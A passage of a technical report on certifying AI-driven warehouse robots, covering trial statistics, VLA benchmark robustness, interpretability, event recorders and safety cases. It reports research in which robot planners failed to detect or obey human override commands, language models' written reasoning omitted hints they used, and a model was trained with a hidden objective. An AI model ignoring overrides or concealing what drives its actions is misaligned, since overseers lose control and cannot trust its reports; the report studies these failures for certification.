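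Testers can learn where a robot lands and how hard by letting it fall across several force plates, which are plates in the floor that record the force on them many times a second. If the robot topples like a rigid column, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. A crash-test dummy underneath records the load on the head, neck and chest. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center ran tests of this kind with robot arms in 2007, using a dummy from the car industry. The usual car dummy represents a seated adult in a frontal crash, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens to a kneeling picker when a robot lands on them, but it is still useful for comparing a padded robot shoulder with a bare one.

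A fall can wreck the robot, so the maker should use simulation to find the worst postures to fall from and physically test only those. Site trials come last. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensible routine for robot arms. A trained evaluator first runs each new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene like the test driver of an automated car, before it goes to other laboratories. For a walking robot, the supervisor's pendant has to make it sit rather than cut its power.

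### What fifty clean trials prove

Suppose the robot sits down safely in all 50 tests. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 50 successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when p is 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the robot could still fail as often as once in 17 attempts. The rule of three for operating hours follows from the same reasoning.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
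|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test in the last column is less likely to reject a good robot. To have a 90% chance of passing a test that permits no failures, a robot has to be about 28 times better than the limit, as with operating hours. With 473 trials and one permitted failure, it has to be only nine times better.

The maker must fix the permitted number of failures beforehand and report every attempt. A robot that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 50-trial test. If its maker quietly runs the test 14 times, the chance of at least one pass is more than 50%. The trials must also differ, because fifty sits from one posture on one floor provide little more information than a few.

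Testers can create a rare event instead of waiting for it, which makes such numbers useful even against a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries an hour. Suppose somebody shoves the robot hard once in 1,000 hours. If 299 laboratory shoves show that it falls at most 1% of the time, hard shoves cause at most one fall in 100,000 hours. That is a tenth of the limit of 10⁻⁴ falls an hour from the near-miss calculation. The least certain figure is then the guess about how often people shove the robot, which the maker can check on site.

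### How learned policies behave in unfamiliar conditions

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023 in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models complete more than 90% of the tasks, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. They made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, then tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. In one group of tasks, moving the objects cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90% to zero, and that of π0.5 to 38%.

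The models seemed to be replaying memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm carried out the usual task anyway.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how seven kinds of change affected ten models. The changes included moving the camera up to twice as far from the scene, swinging it around the scene and starting the arm in a different pose. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a new starting pose, while new backgrounds lowered it by only 16 points. A walking robot stops in a slightly different place and posture each time, so these two weaknesses would matter a great deal in a warehouse. When Fei and colleagues made two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved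 version of OpenVLA, did worse than the separate effects would predict, so testing one condition at a time gives too favourable a result.

Newer policies do much better on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes one that completed 87.8% of the altered tasks, compared with 98.2% of the originals. It reached 96.2% when the starting poses changed, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements remained difficult. Another policy, π0.5, scored 85.7% overall.

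A different list of disturbances produces much lower scores. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, using 93,800 runs. The models completed 79% to 97% of the undisturbed tasks but only 40% to 63% of the disturbed ones. π0.5 was again among the best, but its success rate fell from 97% to 62.7%. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average, and a delay between command and movement cut it by about half. Strong motion blur, which a walking robot could easily produce, reduced π0.5's success rate almost to zero.

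The results on wording differ even more. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 81.5% of tasks when Fei and colleagues rewrote the instructions, in some cases by adding irrelevant chat. In *LIBERO-MOR*, adding competing content to the instruction cut the same model's success almost to zero. An assessor should therefore ask which disturbances were tested to produce a robustness score, and should not expect a good result on one set of disturbances to carry over to another.

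These experiments all used simulated arms, and their scores count only completed tasks. A robot that freezes and one that drops a tote on somebody's foot would get the same score, so a certifier needs to record how each run failed.

Experiments with physical robots are smaller and have mostly compared policies with one another. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions compared seven policies in pairs on a robot arm. They chose their own tasks and did not know which policy was which. From 612 comparisons, Atreya and colleagues could rank the policies more accurately than with a conventional fixed set of tasks. To check the ranking, the evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 runs. But the best of the seven policies may still be unsafe. The evaluators also did not vary one condition at a time, so the results do not include a drop in success that can be compared with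 those measured in simulation.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones on three types of two-armed robot, with 30 policies integrated into its software. Three people score each physical run without knowing which policy produced it. Each policy gets ten runs per physical task, so even one with a perfect score could still fail 26% of the time. The physical tasks differ from the simulated ones, so a maker cannot compare the two sets of scores to measure how closely the simulation matches reality.

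### Judging harm and obeying people

A robot can pick up the right object and still do something dangerous with it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether a model recognises such danger. The researchers wrote questions, based on material such as hospital injury reports, about whether an action would be undesirable, and compared the models' answers with people's. The highest agreement was 84.3%, reached by a model that was given a written set of rules. A second version, released later that year, added generated videos of scenes that turn dangerous and questions about a robot's physical limits. Both versions test general vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini, without a physical robot.

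A correct answer does not show that the robot uses the same knowledge to control its arm. The model that produces the answer may be separate from the one that controls the arm, and a policy that acts on random letters is clearly not using all the knowledge available to it. The maker would learn more by putting an unlabelled bottle among the totes and seeing whether the robot picks it up.

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can stay in control of a robot. They ran four planners, programs that choose a robot's next action, through 125 scenarios in simulated homes. The scenarios covered forbidden actions, degraded sensors, recovery from faults, software upgrades during a task and human override. Two planners could not detect an override. A third, which writes its own control code, detected 56% of overrides and complied with 40%. The fourth had an added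 layer of permission checks and complied every time. It completed only 69.6% of its tasks, while the others completed 88% to 90%, but part of that gap reflects its compliance, because a robot that obeys an order to stop may leave its task unfinished.

These results partly follow from how the researchers built the planners. Two of the four are simplified stand-ins for published systems, and the experiment used no trained VLA or physical robot. All four scored close to 100% on recovery, which Qin and colleagues attribute to scenarios that were too easy. The scenarios are still a useful checklist, since few makers would think to test what happens when an update arrives while the robot is holding a tote. Other researchers have built tests of how such systems respond to malicious instructions, and makers should include some of those too.

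### When a simulation counts as evidence

Under UN guidance, the maker should show that a simulation is credible before its results count. The maker has to describe what the simulation leaves out, check the software for errors, compare its results with physical tests and state the remaining uncertainty. Even small mismatches between simulated and real conditions can matter. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026), a summary of a panel discussion among engineers, gives the example of a model that was trained on simulated 1080p images and would fail with a real camera of 800 by 600 pixels.

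For balance, the maker can measure the simulation's error directly. Suppose the simulation predicts that the example robot can recover from any shove that leaves it moving at up to 1.65 m/s. The maker picks 59 combinations of direction, load and floor at random and, in each, shoves the real robot harder and harder until the hoist has to catch it. In the worst case, the real limit is 0.15 m/s below the prediction. The maker can then say with 95% confidence that the simulation is too optimistic by no more than 0.15 m/s in at least 95% of such combinations, so it should claim a limit of 1.5 m/s. If none of the tested floors was wet, the simulation provides no evidence about wet floors.

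The other 5% of combinations limit what the maker can claim, however many simulations it runs. A million simulated shoves without a fall would show that the simulated robot falls fewer than three times in a million, but the real robot might fall in many of the cases that the simulation gets wrong. Reducing the 5% to 1% takes 299 physical comparisons.

Simulated camera images are harder to validate, because no single number measures how far a simulated aisle differs from a real one. For a person detector, the maker should use simulation mainly to look for failures. If the detector misses a simulated picker behind a half-open door, testers can recreate the scene with a dummy and check whether the failure is real. A simulated success is weaker evidence, since the person may have been easier to detect in the simulated image than in a real one.

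### Keeping the tests secret

A maker who knows the test can train for it without meaning to cheat. Fei and colleagues used their benchmark's tools to generate more than 20,000 extra training runs, then trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its score rose from 68% to about 80% overall, and from 56% to 93% when camera viewpoints changed. Some of this improvement is genuine, since a robot that has seen more viewpoints should cope better with new ones. But the higher score is weak evidence of how the robot will handle changes that the tools cannot generate. A purchased VLA may also have been trained on published test scenes, and the maker often cannot inspect its training data.

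*RoboDojo* uses public layouts for its main scores, so that anyone can reproduce them, and runs policies on hidden layouts to catch those that fit only the public set. For approval, a robot should pass or fail on the hidden tests. The approving body could publish the kinds of scenario, their ranges and the pass rules, but keep the scenes secret. It should draw new scenes for every attempt, because the maker learns from each failure, and could then publish the used ones for makers to train on. Atreya and colleagues warn that even a physical test with many independent evaluators may stop being a good measure once developers start aiming at it.

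### A minimum test file for the example robot

The test file below is an illustration written for this report, not an adopted standard. Most parts have 299 trials because that many trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

| Part | Test | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Assessor picks 30 recorded failures at random and follows each to its cause | Every failure has an explanation and a fix, or a reason for not fixing it; the tested software is the version for sale |
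| Balance in simulation | 100,000 shoves with varied loads and floors | No falls up to the claimed limit plus the error from 59 physical comparisons |
| Shoves | 299 shoves up to the claimed limit, on a slack hoist | No falls |
| Controlled sit | 299 sits from varied postures, half of them with a full tote | No falls, and each sit within the time the maker has declared |
| Falls | 10 falls onto dummies and force plates, from the worst simulated postures | Robot lands inside its declared fall zone; dummy readings go into the injury estimate |
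| Arm contact | Sensor in place of each body part that an arm could touch | Every reading within the ISO/TS 15066 limits; no contact with the head |
| Detecting people | 299 approaches each to dummies that are upright, crouching, half hidden or lying down | Robot stops in time in every approach |
| Hidden tasks | 299 listed tasks with new layouts, lighting and wording | No dropped totes, collisions or departures from the permitted area; a safe failure to finish is allowed |
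| Requests to refuse | 299 hidden requests outside the operational design domain | Robot carries out none of them |
| Stopping | 299 stops at random moments, by button, pendant or lost connection | Every stop ends in the planned safe state |
| Site trial | 20 robots for 1,500 hours each, with people at least 4.4 m away | No falls, and an explanation for every protective stop |

The parts with 299 trials each add up to nearly 2,700 trials. At ten minutes per trial, they would take about 450 hours, or eleven weeks with one robot working one shift a day. The site trial would take another four and a half months, and its 30,000 hours would support the limit of 10⁻⁴ falls an hour.

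The detector part of the test can only rule out a poor detector early, because 299 approaches are far too few to confirm a target of one miss in a million. The maker would still need to run the long background trial on site before relying on the detector.

Many good robots would also fail the tests in the file. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the 1% limit, would have only a 7% chance of completing all the 299-trial parts without a failure. With 473 trials and one failure allowed in each part, its chance of passing them all would rise to 46%. The maker should be allowed to choose the longer version of any part before that part begins. If the robot fails a part, the maker should find the cause, change the robot and repeat the whole part with new scenes. Both results should stay in the file.

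## Interpretability and explanation as conditions of approval

A robot can pass every certification test for a bad reason. For example, a person detector that has learned to find yellow vests will succeed whenever the test dummies wear them. Many people therefore want regulators to require "explainable" robots, but the word covers four demands that differ greatly in cost and in what a certifier would learn from them. Suppose the example robot walks towards a kneeling picker until its safety controller stops it.

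| Demand | What it would supply after this near miss | What a certifier could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what the robot sensed and did | Camera images, joint positions, commands and the time of the stop | Whether the safety controller acted in time |
| An account that a user can follow | A message that somebody was too close | Whether staff can tell what to do next |
| An explanation that engineers can check | A replay in which the VLA turns away if the picker is standing up | Whether the maker can find a cause and test a repair |
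| Knowledge of the internal computation | The patterns inside the network that produced the step forward | How the robot will probably behave in situations nobody has tested |

Interpretability methods try to find out how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. This is the knowledge in the last row, and it would be the most useful to a certifier. The record is the easiest to provide, and engineers need it before they can check any explanation of an accident. A user's account can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the network. For example, a message that somebody was too close is true if it comes from the laser scanner, whatever the VLA was computing.

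### What existing texts require

EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Development and post-operation explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Operational explainability serves the people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

The applicant has to work out what engineers, certifiers and investigators each need to know, and choose methods that explain either the whole model or a single output. EASA's examples for image networks include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. EASA calls these examples illustrative because the research is still developing. The applicant should also build in an indication of the model's confidence, monitors that compare its inputs and outputs with set limits, and a way to record the results.

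Operational explanations should suit the user's expertise and the time available. EASA warns that a long explanation is useless to someone who cannot absorb it in an emergency. A person and the example robot walking towards each other close a one-metre gap in about 0.4 s, so a picker has no time to read anything. A lamp that shows the robot is about to sit would help more, and the supervisor can read the details afterwards. EASA also wants applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid, but doesn't suggest how.

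The concept paper only partly fits a warehouse robot. EASA sees no need for operational explanations at Level 3B, where the AI acts without supervision, because there is no end user. The example robot has no pilot either, but pickers work all around it. EASA also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and provides for reducing the remaining risk in other ways, so even in aviation, approval does not require full knowledge of the computation.

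IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, a manual with example scenarios reaches level 1. At level 3 they can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't set a level that products must reach, so a claim to meet it means little unless the maker names the group and the level. An assessor could check a level 4 claim by asking the robot what it would do in a situation and then staging that situation.

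The rules on recording are more definite. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months. For machines, the Commission has yet to write the matching duties that the Omnibus requires, but the Machinery Regulation already requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on the decisions of software that performs safety functions. The data must be kept for a year. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the rule would not apply to most robots.

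UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires cars to store a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators can tell from these entries whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system braked. With a robot, they would most want to know why it acted as it did.

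### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" that continuously records its sensor readings and relevant internal states. "Ethical" here refers to accountability. Winfield and Jirotka argued that nobody could fairly assign responsibility for an accident without a way to find out how and why the robot caused it.

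Flight recorders are useful partly because investigators understand the recorded data. Airspeed and rudder position have plain physical meanings, and engineers know the rules that connect the pilot's controls to the aircraft's movements. A VLA's recorder would store images and commands, but billions of weights determine how the model gets from one to the other. The recorder therefore has to store enough for engineers to rerun the same model on the same inputs.

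To replay a robot's decision, engineers need the images, the instruction, the joint readings and the exact software version. They may also need the random numbers, because some VLAs, such as π0.5, start from random noise when they generate a movement. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, reused the original noise when they replayed internal states on a physical arm. If a replay reproduces the recorded commands, engineers can recalculate the model's internal states, so the robot doesn't need to store them. They can then change one detail, such as the colour of the picker's vest, and see whether the command changes.

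A certifier can test replay before approval. The maker provokes 59 stops and stumbles at random moments, and each replay must match the recorded commands within a stated tolerance. If all 59 match, the certifier can be 95% confident that replay fails no more than 5% of the time.

Storage is manageable if the robot does not keep everything. Three cameras taking ten pictures a second, at 100 kB each, produce 10.8 GB an hour, or about 22 million GB a year across the fleet. The robot can keep overwriting a half-hour buffer of 5.4 GB and save its contents after a fall, a protective stop or a report from staff. It should keep a small summary for longer, since EASA also wants recorded data to reveal trends. EASA asks for crash-protected memory on aircraft only for accident investigation, not for routine monitoring. A robot's memory also needs some protection, at least against the robot's own fall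 and a battery fire.

A record of images and commands can still fail to show who was responsible. One of the seven measures in Qin and colleagues' benchmark is the completeness of a robot's records. A good record shows who requested an action, who or what carried it out, which permission check applied and whether a person intervened. Several workers and a warehouse computer may all send instructions to the example robot, so its recorder should identify the sender of each one.

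### Finding and changing features inside a VLA

As a VLA processes an image and an instruction, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a mug or slow movement. To check whether a feature matters, they change it, which is called steering, and see whether the robot moves differently.

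In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to its layer's output, and they labelled each pattern by the words it made most likely. They found neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up", even though the model produces only movements. They then held groups of these neurons at a set strength.

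One study tested OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, running each task ten times per setting. The "fast" groups moved the gripper 28% further on average than the "slow" groups. The effect ranged from almost none to large, depending on the setting.

Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on a physical arm with ten runs per condition. The "low" group made the arm carry a toy lower, but the "high" group changed little. In the speed test, the "slow" group produced the smallest movements. But the researchers only calculated the steered movements and let the arm carry out the normal ones, so the test does not show how the arm would have behaved at the lower speed. They had trained the model on both physical tasks beforehand, so these results do not show that steering works on unseen tasks. They also found that the meaning of a pattern can shift between models and tasks, so a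 certifier could not assume that a neuron labelled "slow" would keep its meaning after an update.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these responses by rewriting the neurons' activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders for five VLAs and found features for 79 concepts. But switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, probably because several features carry the same concept.

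A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct a model's activations closely and still lose information the model needs. One type, which averaged over the 50 action positions that π0.5 processes together, reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers fed its reconstructions back into the model, average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Other work has changed how policies behave. According to Grant and colleagues, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) made OpenVLA and π0.5 less successful by suppressing features linked to events during a task. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a simple linear correction to change which object π0.5 chose and how it gripped that object. Grant and colleagues argue, however, that changing one feature cannot show whether a policy recognises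 an object or just remembers where it usually is.

### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

To separate these possibilities, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and used them to overwrite its activations during another, with a different scene and instruction. π0.5 reproduced the movement of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a physical arm, it did so in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size produced that movement at most once in 23 trials. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, and sometimes closed its gripper on empty air.

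They conclude that the model ties its movements to fixed coordinates, not to objects, which would explain why moving objects slightly ruins its performance on benchmarks. The experiment shows that the layers they overwrote store a position, but not that the policy normally ignores where the object is. These were the last two of the 18 layers in the part that generates movements, so overwriting them is close to replaying the commands. Without the overwriting, the arm reached for the moved object correctly. The results also depend on the model and the measure. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, the recorded task dominated in 57% of comparisons by one measure of similarity and 6.7% by another. All the tests used tasks the models had been trained on.

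A simpler experiment in the same study may be more useful to a certifier. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of one group of tasks with no instruction, apparently because the scene showed which task to do. Yet a simple classifier could use each model's activations to identify, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of instruction the model had received. The activations carried information about the instruction, but it often had little effect on what the models did. An auditor who found a feature for "do not" therefore could not conclude that the robot obeys those words.

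Research on this question has barely started. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic study of how VLAs internally process different changes to an instruction. It examines π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T.

### Predicting failure from activations

A failure detector only has to learn which activations tend to precede or accompany failure, without explaining the computation. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads the last layer of a VLA and produces a failure score as the robot works, adding less than a millisecond per decision. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others, so it is one of the few methods with evidence from unseen tasks.

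In simulation, with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, the better of two versions scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for random guessing. The researchers also ran π0-FAST on a physical arm, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and holding back three tasks as unseen. The simpler version again did best, though another method came close.

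A detector with a score of 78% can still miss most failures. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that falsely stops 5% of successful runs would catch only about 29% of failures. A robot that did 20 tasks an hour would stop needlessly about once an hour. The 78% is also based on the highest score in each whole run, so a warning after a tote had hit the floor could count as a success. In one physical example, the warning came only after an object had slipped out of the gripper, although some warnings in simulation came much earlier.

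*SAFE* uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to choose the threshold for a warning. Under its assumptions, the method limits how often a successful run triggers a false alarm. A certifier needs to know how often the detector misses a failure, and the method does not limit that rate. The detector is also trained to predict whether the robot completes its task, not whether anyone is in danger, so handing a child a bottle of bleach would count as a success if that was the task.

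### Whether written reasoning matches the movement

Some VLAs write out a plan before they move. The plan looks like the explanation a user or investigator wants. In 2024 Michał Zawalski and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA to do this, and its success rate rose by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from its training. People could also change what the robot did by correcting the written plan, so at least in that model, the text partly guided the movement.

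In 2025 Yilin Wu and colleagues found that a robot policy could write a correct plan and then make a movement that did not achieve it, especially in unfamiliar conditions. They improved the match between plan and movement by simulating several possible movements and choosing the one whose result best fitted the plan.

In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions for language models. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Many VLAs are built on language models, so a robot's plan may also leave out the cue that decided its movement.

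A maker can partly test whether a robot's written plan controls its arm by changing "left" to "right" in the plan and checking whether the arm follows. If it doesn't, the plan isn't controlling the arm. But even an arm that always follows the plan may also be using a cue that the plan omits, such as a stain on the floor next to the trolley.

### Should approval depend on interpretability?

The best reason to require interpretability is that testing cannot reach the rarest cases. If engineers could see that a person detector relied on yellow vests, they would know to test it on a person in a brown coat, without waiting for one to turn up among millions of approaches. Access to a model's internals can also reveal faults that don't show in its behaviour. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams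 with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. The training data helped a great deal, though, so the experiment did not test interpretability alone.

The main objection to requiring explanations is that a wrong one can be worse than none. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed. Those maps could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. If the law required an explanation for every movement a robot made, makers would supply one, but assessors often could not tell whether it was true.

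Opponents can also point out that aviation accepts some things mainly on their performance. Examiners license pilots without knowing how their brains work, and aircraft makers use commercial microprocessors whose full designs they never see. These precedents are weaker for a new VLA because people don't have the long experience of its mistakes that they have of pilots' mistakes. A new VLA also lacks a microprocessor's exact specification and the millions of identical units that are often already in use.

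How much interpretability matters depends on what protects people from each hazard. If a verified speed limit keeps the robot from hitting someone, the certifier does not need to know why the VLA commanded a higher speed. If the only protection against handing over bleach is the VLA's judgement, understanding how it computes its actions would be very valuable, but nobody can yet provide that understanding reliably. Requiring interpretability for all robots would therefore keep out those whose safety doesn't depend on the VLA, while giving little assurance about the others. It would be better to restrict the tasks that rely on the VLA's judgement.

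### What a certifier can ask for now

| Requirement | How to use it now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder with software versions and random numbers | Demand it | Ordinary engineering, and an assessor can test it |
| Clear signals and stop messages for staff | Demand them | They can come from the safety controller, and the maker can test whether people understand them |
| Replay of serious events with one detail changed at a time | Demand it | Needs only the record and the model |
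| Failure detector that reads activations | Supporting evidence | Catches some failures on unseen tasks but misses many |
| Features and saliency maps | Supporting evidence | Can suggest tests, but may misdescribe the computation |
| Written plans | Supporting evidence | Sometimes guide the movement, but can omit its cause |
| Steering as a safety function | Not ready | Uneven effects, and labels may not survive an update |
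| Full account of how the VLA chooses each movement | Not ready | Nobody has produced one for a large VLA |

The replay requirement affects how a maker buys a VLA. A supplier that keeps its weights secret could run the replays itself, but the investigator would then depend on a company with a stake in the result. The purchase contract should give an independent laboratory access to the exact version under investigation, even after the supplier has replaced it.

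A maker may use a failure detector to stop the robot more often, but not to justify relaxing another safeguard. Even extra stops add risk for a walking robot, because it could fall each time it sits down. Features and saliency maps should be used only to suggest tests, and only the test results should count as evidence. For example, if a map indicates that the detector relies on vests, the maker should run a trial with a brown coat instead and submit the result.

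An authority could test whether a method is ready for a larger role in approval by using planted faults. It could train many copies of a VLA, plant a fault in some of them and ask the method's developers to identify the faulty copies. If they identified all 59 of 59, the method would probably miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The authority would also need to count how many sound copies they wrongly rejected, since they could catch every faulty copy by rejecting them all.

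## Making the safety case and deciding who judges it

The maker of the example robot now has a hazard analysis, a risk ceiling and test results. Somebody still has to decide whether these justify letting the robot work among people, so the maker connects the results in a safety case, the kind of argument that UN Regulation 185 will require for automated cars.

A safety case begins with a claim that names the place, the task and the acceptable risk. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test or calculation to support it. The results of these tests and calculations are the evidence. Assumptions are things the argument needs but nobody has proved. Doubts are reasons the conclusion could be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, if the robot sits down safely 299 times in a laboratory, those results are evidence that it can sit down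 safely in the warehouse. The argument assumes that the warehouse floor is as dry as the laboratory's, and one doubt might be that every test used a full battery.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the best-known standard for judging such arguments. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so a robot maker would have to adapt it. The standard uses the broad term "item" for whatever is being assessed, because a vehicle's safety can depend on infrastructure and support services. For the example robot, the item could include the ceiling cameras and the arrangements for mopping up spills.

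UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and maintenance. The maker must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find the hazards. The standard sets no pass mark for safety or acceptable level of risk, according to its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A company could therefore conform to UL 4600 with a complete, well-organised argument for accepting a risk that most people would reject.

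UL 4600 requires two checks of the safety case. Experts on the development team assess the technical content, and an independent assessor audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may work for the same company, and the company need not show the case to anyone outside, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. A warehouse owner told that a robot conforms to UL 4600 should ask who assessed the case and request a copy.

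### A safety case for one warehouse

Suppose the maker wants to put 20 robots into one warehouse. It claims they can carry closed totes without fences and cause at most one serious injury in 10 million robot-hours. It allots half of that risk, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per robot-hour, to falls and half to everything else. A short version of the case, with illustrative figures, might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
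|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 trial hours without a fall | The floor stays dry | **Weakest link:** people stayed 4.4 m away during the trial, and falls may be more common near them |
| Somebody is within reach of a fall at most 0.5% of the time | Four weeks of counts of pickers' movements | Pickers move the same way once the robots arrive | Curious staff may come closer |
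| At most one in ten falls with somebody in reach causes a serious injury | 29 falls near dummies, none with a serious reading | The dummies stood where people would | A car dummy is a poor model of a kneeling picker |
| The robot stops before it walks into anybody | Laser scanner and stopping function at PL d; 299 stops | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | The scanner may miss somebody leaning in from a ladder |
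| The robot does only its listed tasks | 299 hidden tasks and 299 requests to refuse | Each tote holds what its barcode indicates | The trials rule out only failure rates above 1% |

Multiplying the figures in the first three claims gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.005 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries an hour, which is exactly the allowance for falls. But if a fall is ten times as likely when somebody is nearby, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the ceiling for all hazards together.

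The maker cannot settle this doubt by running the robots for longer. Twenty robots work 80,000 hours a year but spend only 400 of those hours near people, so collecting 30,000 such hours without a fall would take 75 years. The maker would do better to change the robot so that it stands still on both feet whenever somebody comes within 4.4 m. A standing robot falls mainly because of a failed part or a shove, and engineers can study both in a laboratory. If the owner will not accept the slower work, the maker does not yet have a safety case for letting the robot walk close to people.

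### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

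The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the inquiry report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They searched for documents that would demonstrate its safety instead of looking for gaps. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls such arguments self-fulfilling prophecies. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel could reach hot pipes. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in preparing it, and few knew it existed.

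A robot maker could easily repeat this mistake. After its robot has worked behind barriers for 65,000 hours without injuring anyone, its engineers may feel that the robot is obviously safe and that they only need to write this down.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would focus on what could go wrong. He also recommended keeping them short and writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). He still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. For the example robot, the maker should ask pickers to help with the case, because they know which aisle everybody cuts through at the end of a shift. It should also pay a second team to argue that the robot will injure somebody.

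An independent adviser did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's report, which found that the ministry and QinetiQ failed to ask "some intelligent questions". Haddon-Cave also recalls that a former railway inspector complained to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. An assessor of the example robot should therefore visit the warehouse and try to make the robot fail.

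### Five possible judges

| Judge | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Maker | Knows the robot best | Needs the sale |
| Testing laboratory | Usually the maker or the site's owner | Sees many companies' machines | The customer chooses what it examines |
| Notified body | Maker | The law sets its task and a state supervises it | Competes for makers' business |
| State authority | Public funds or fees | Can refuse, with no stake in the sale | May lack specialists and take years |
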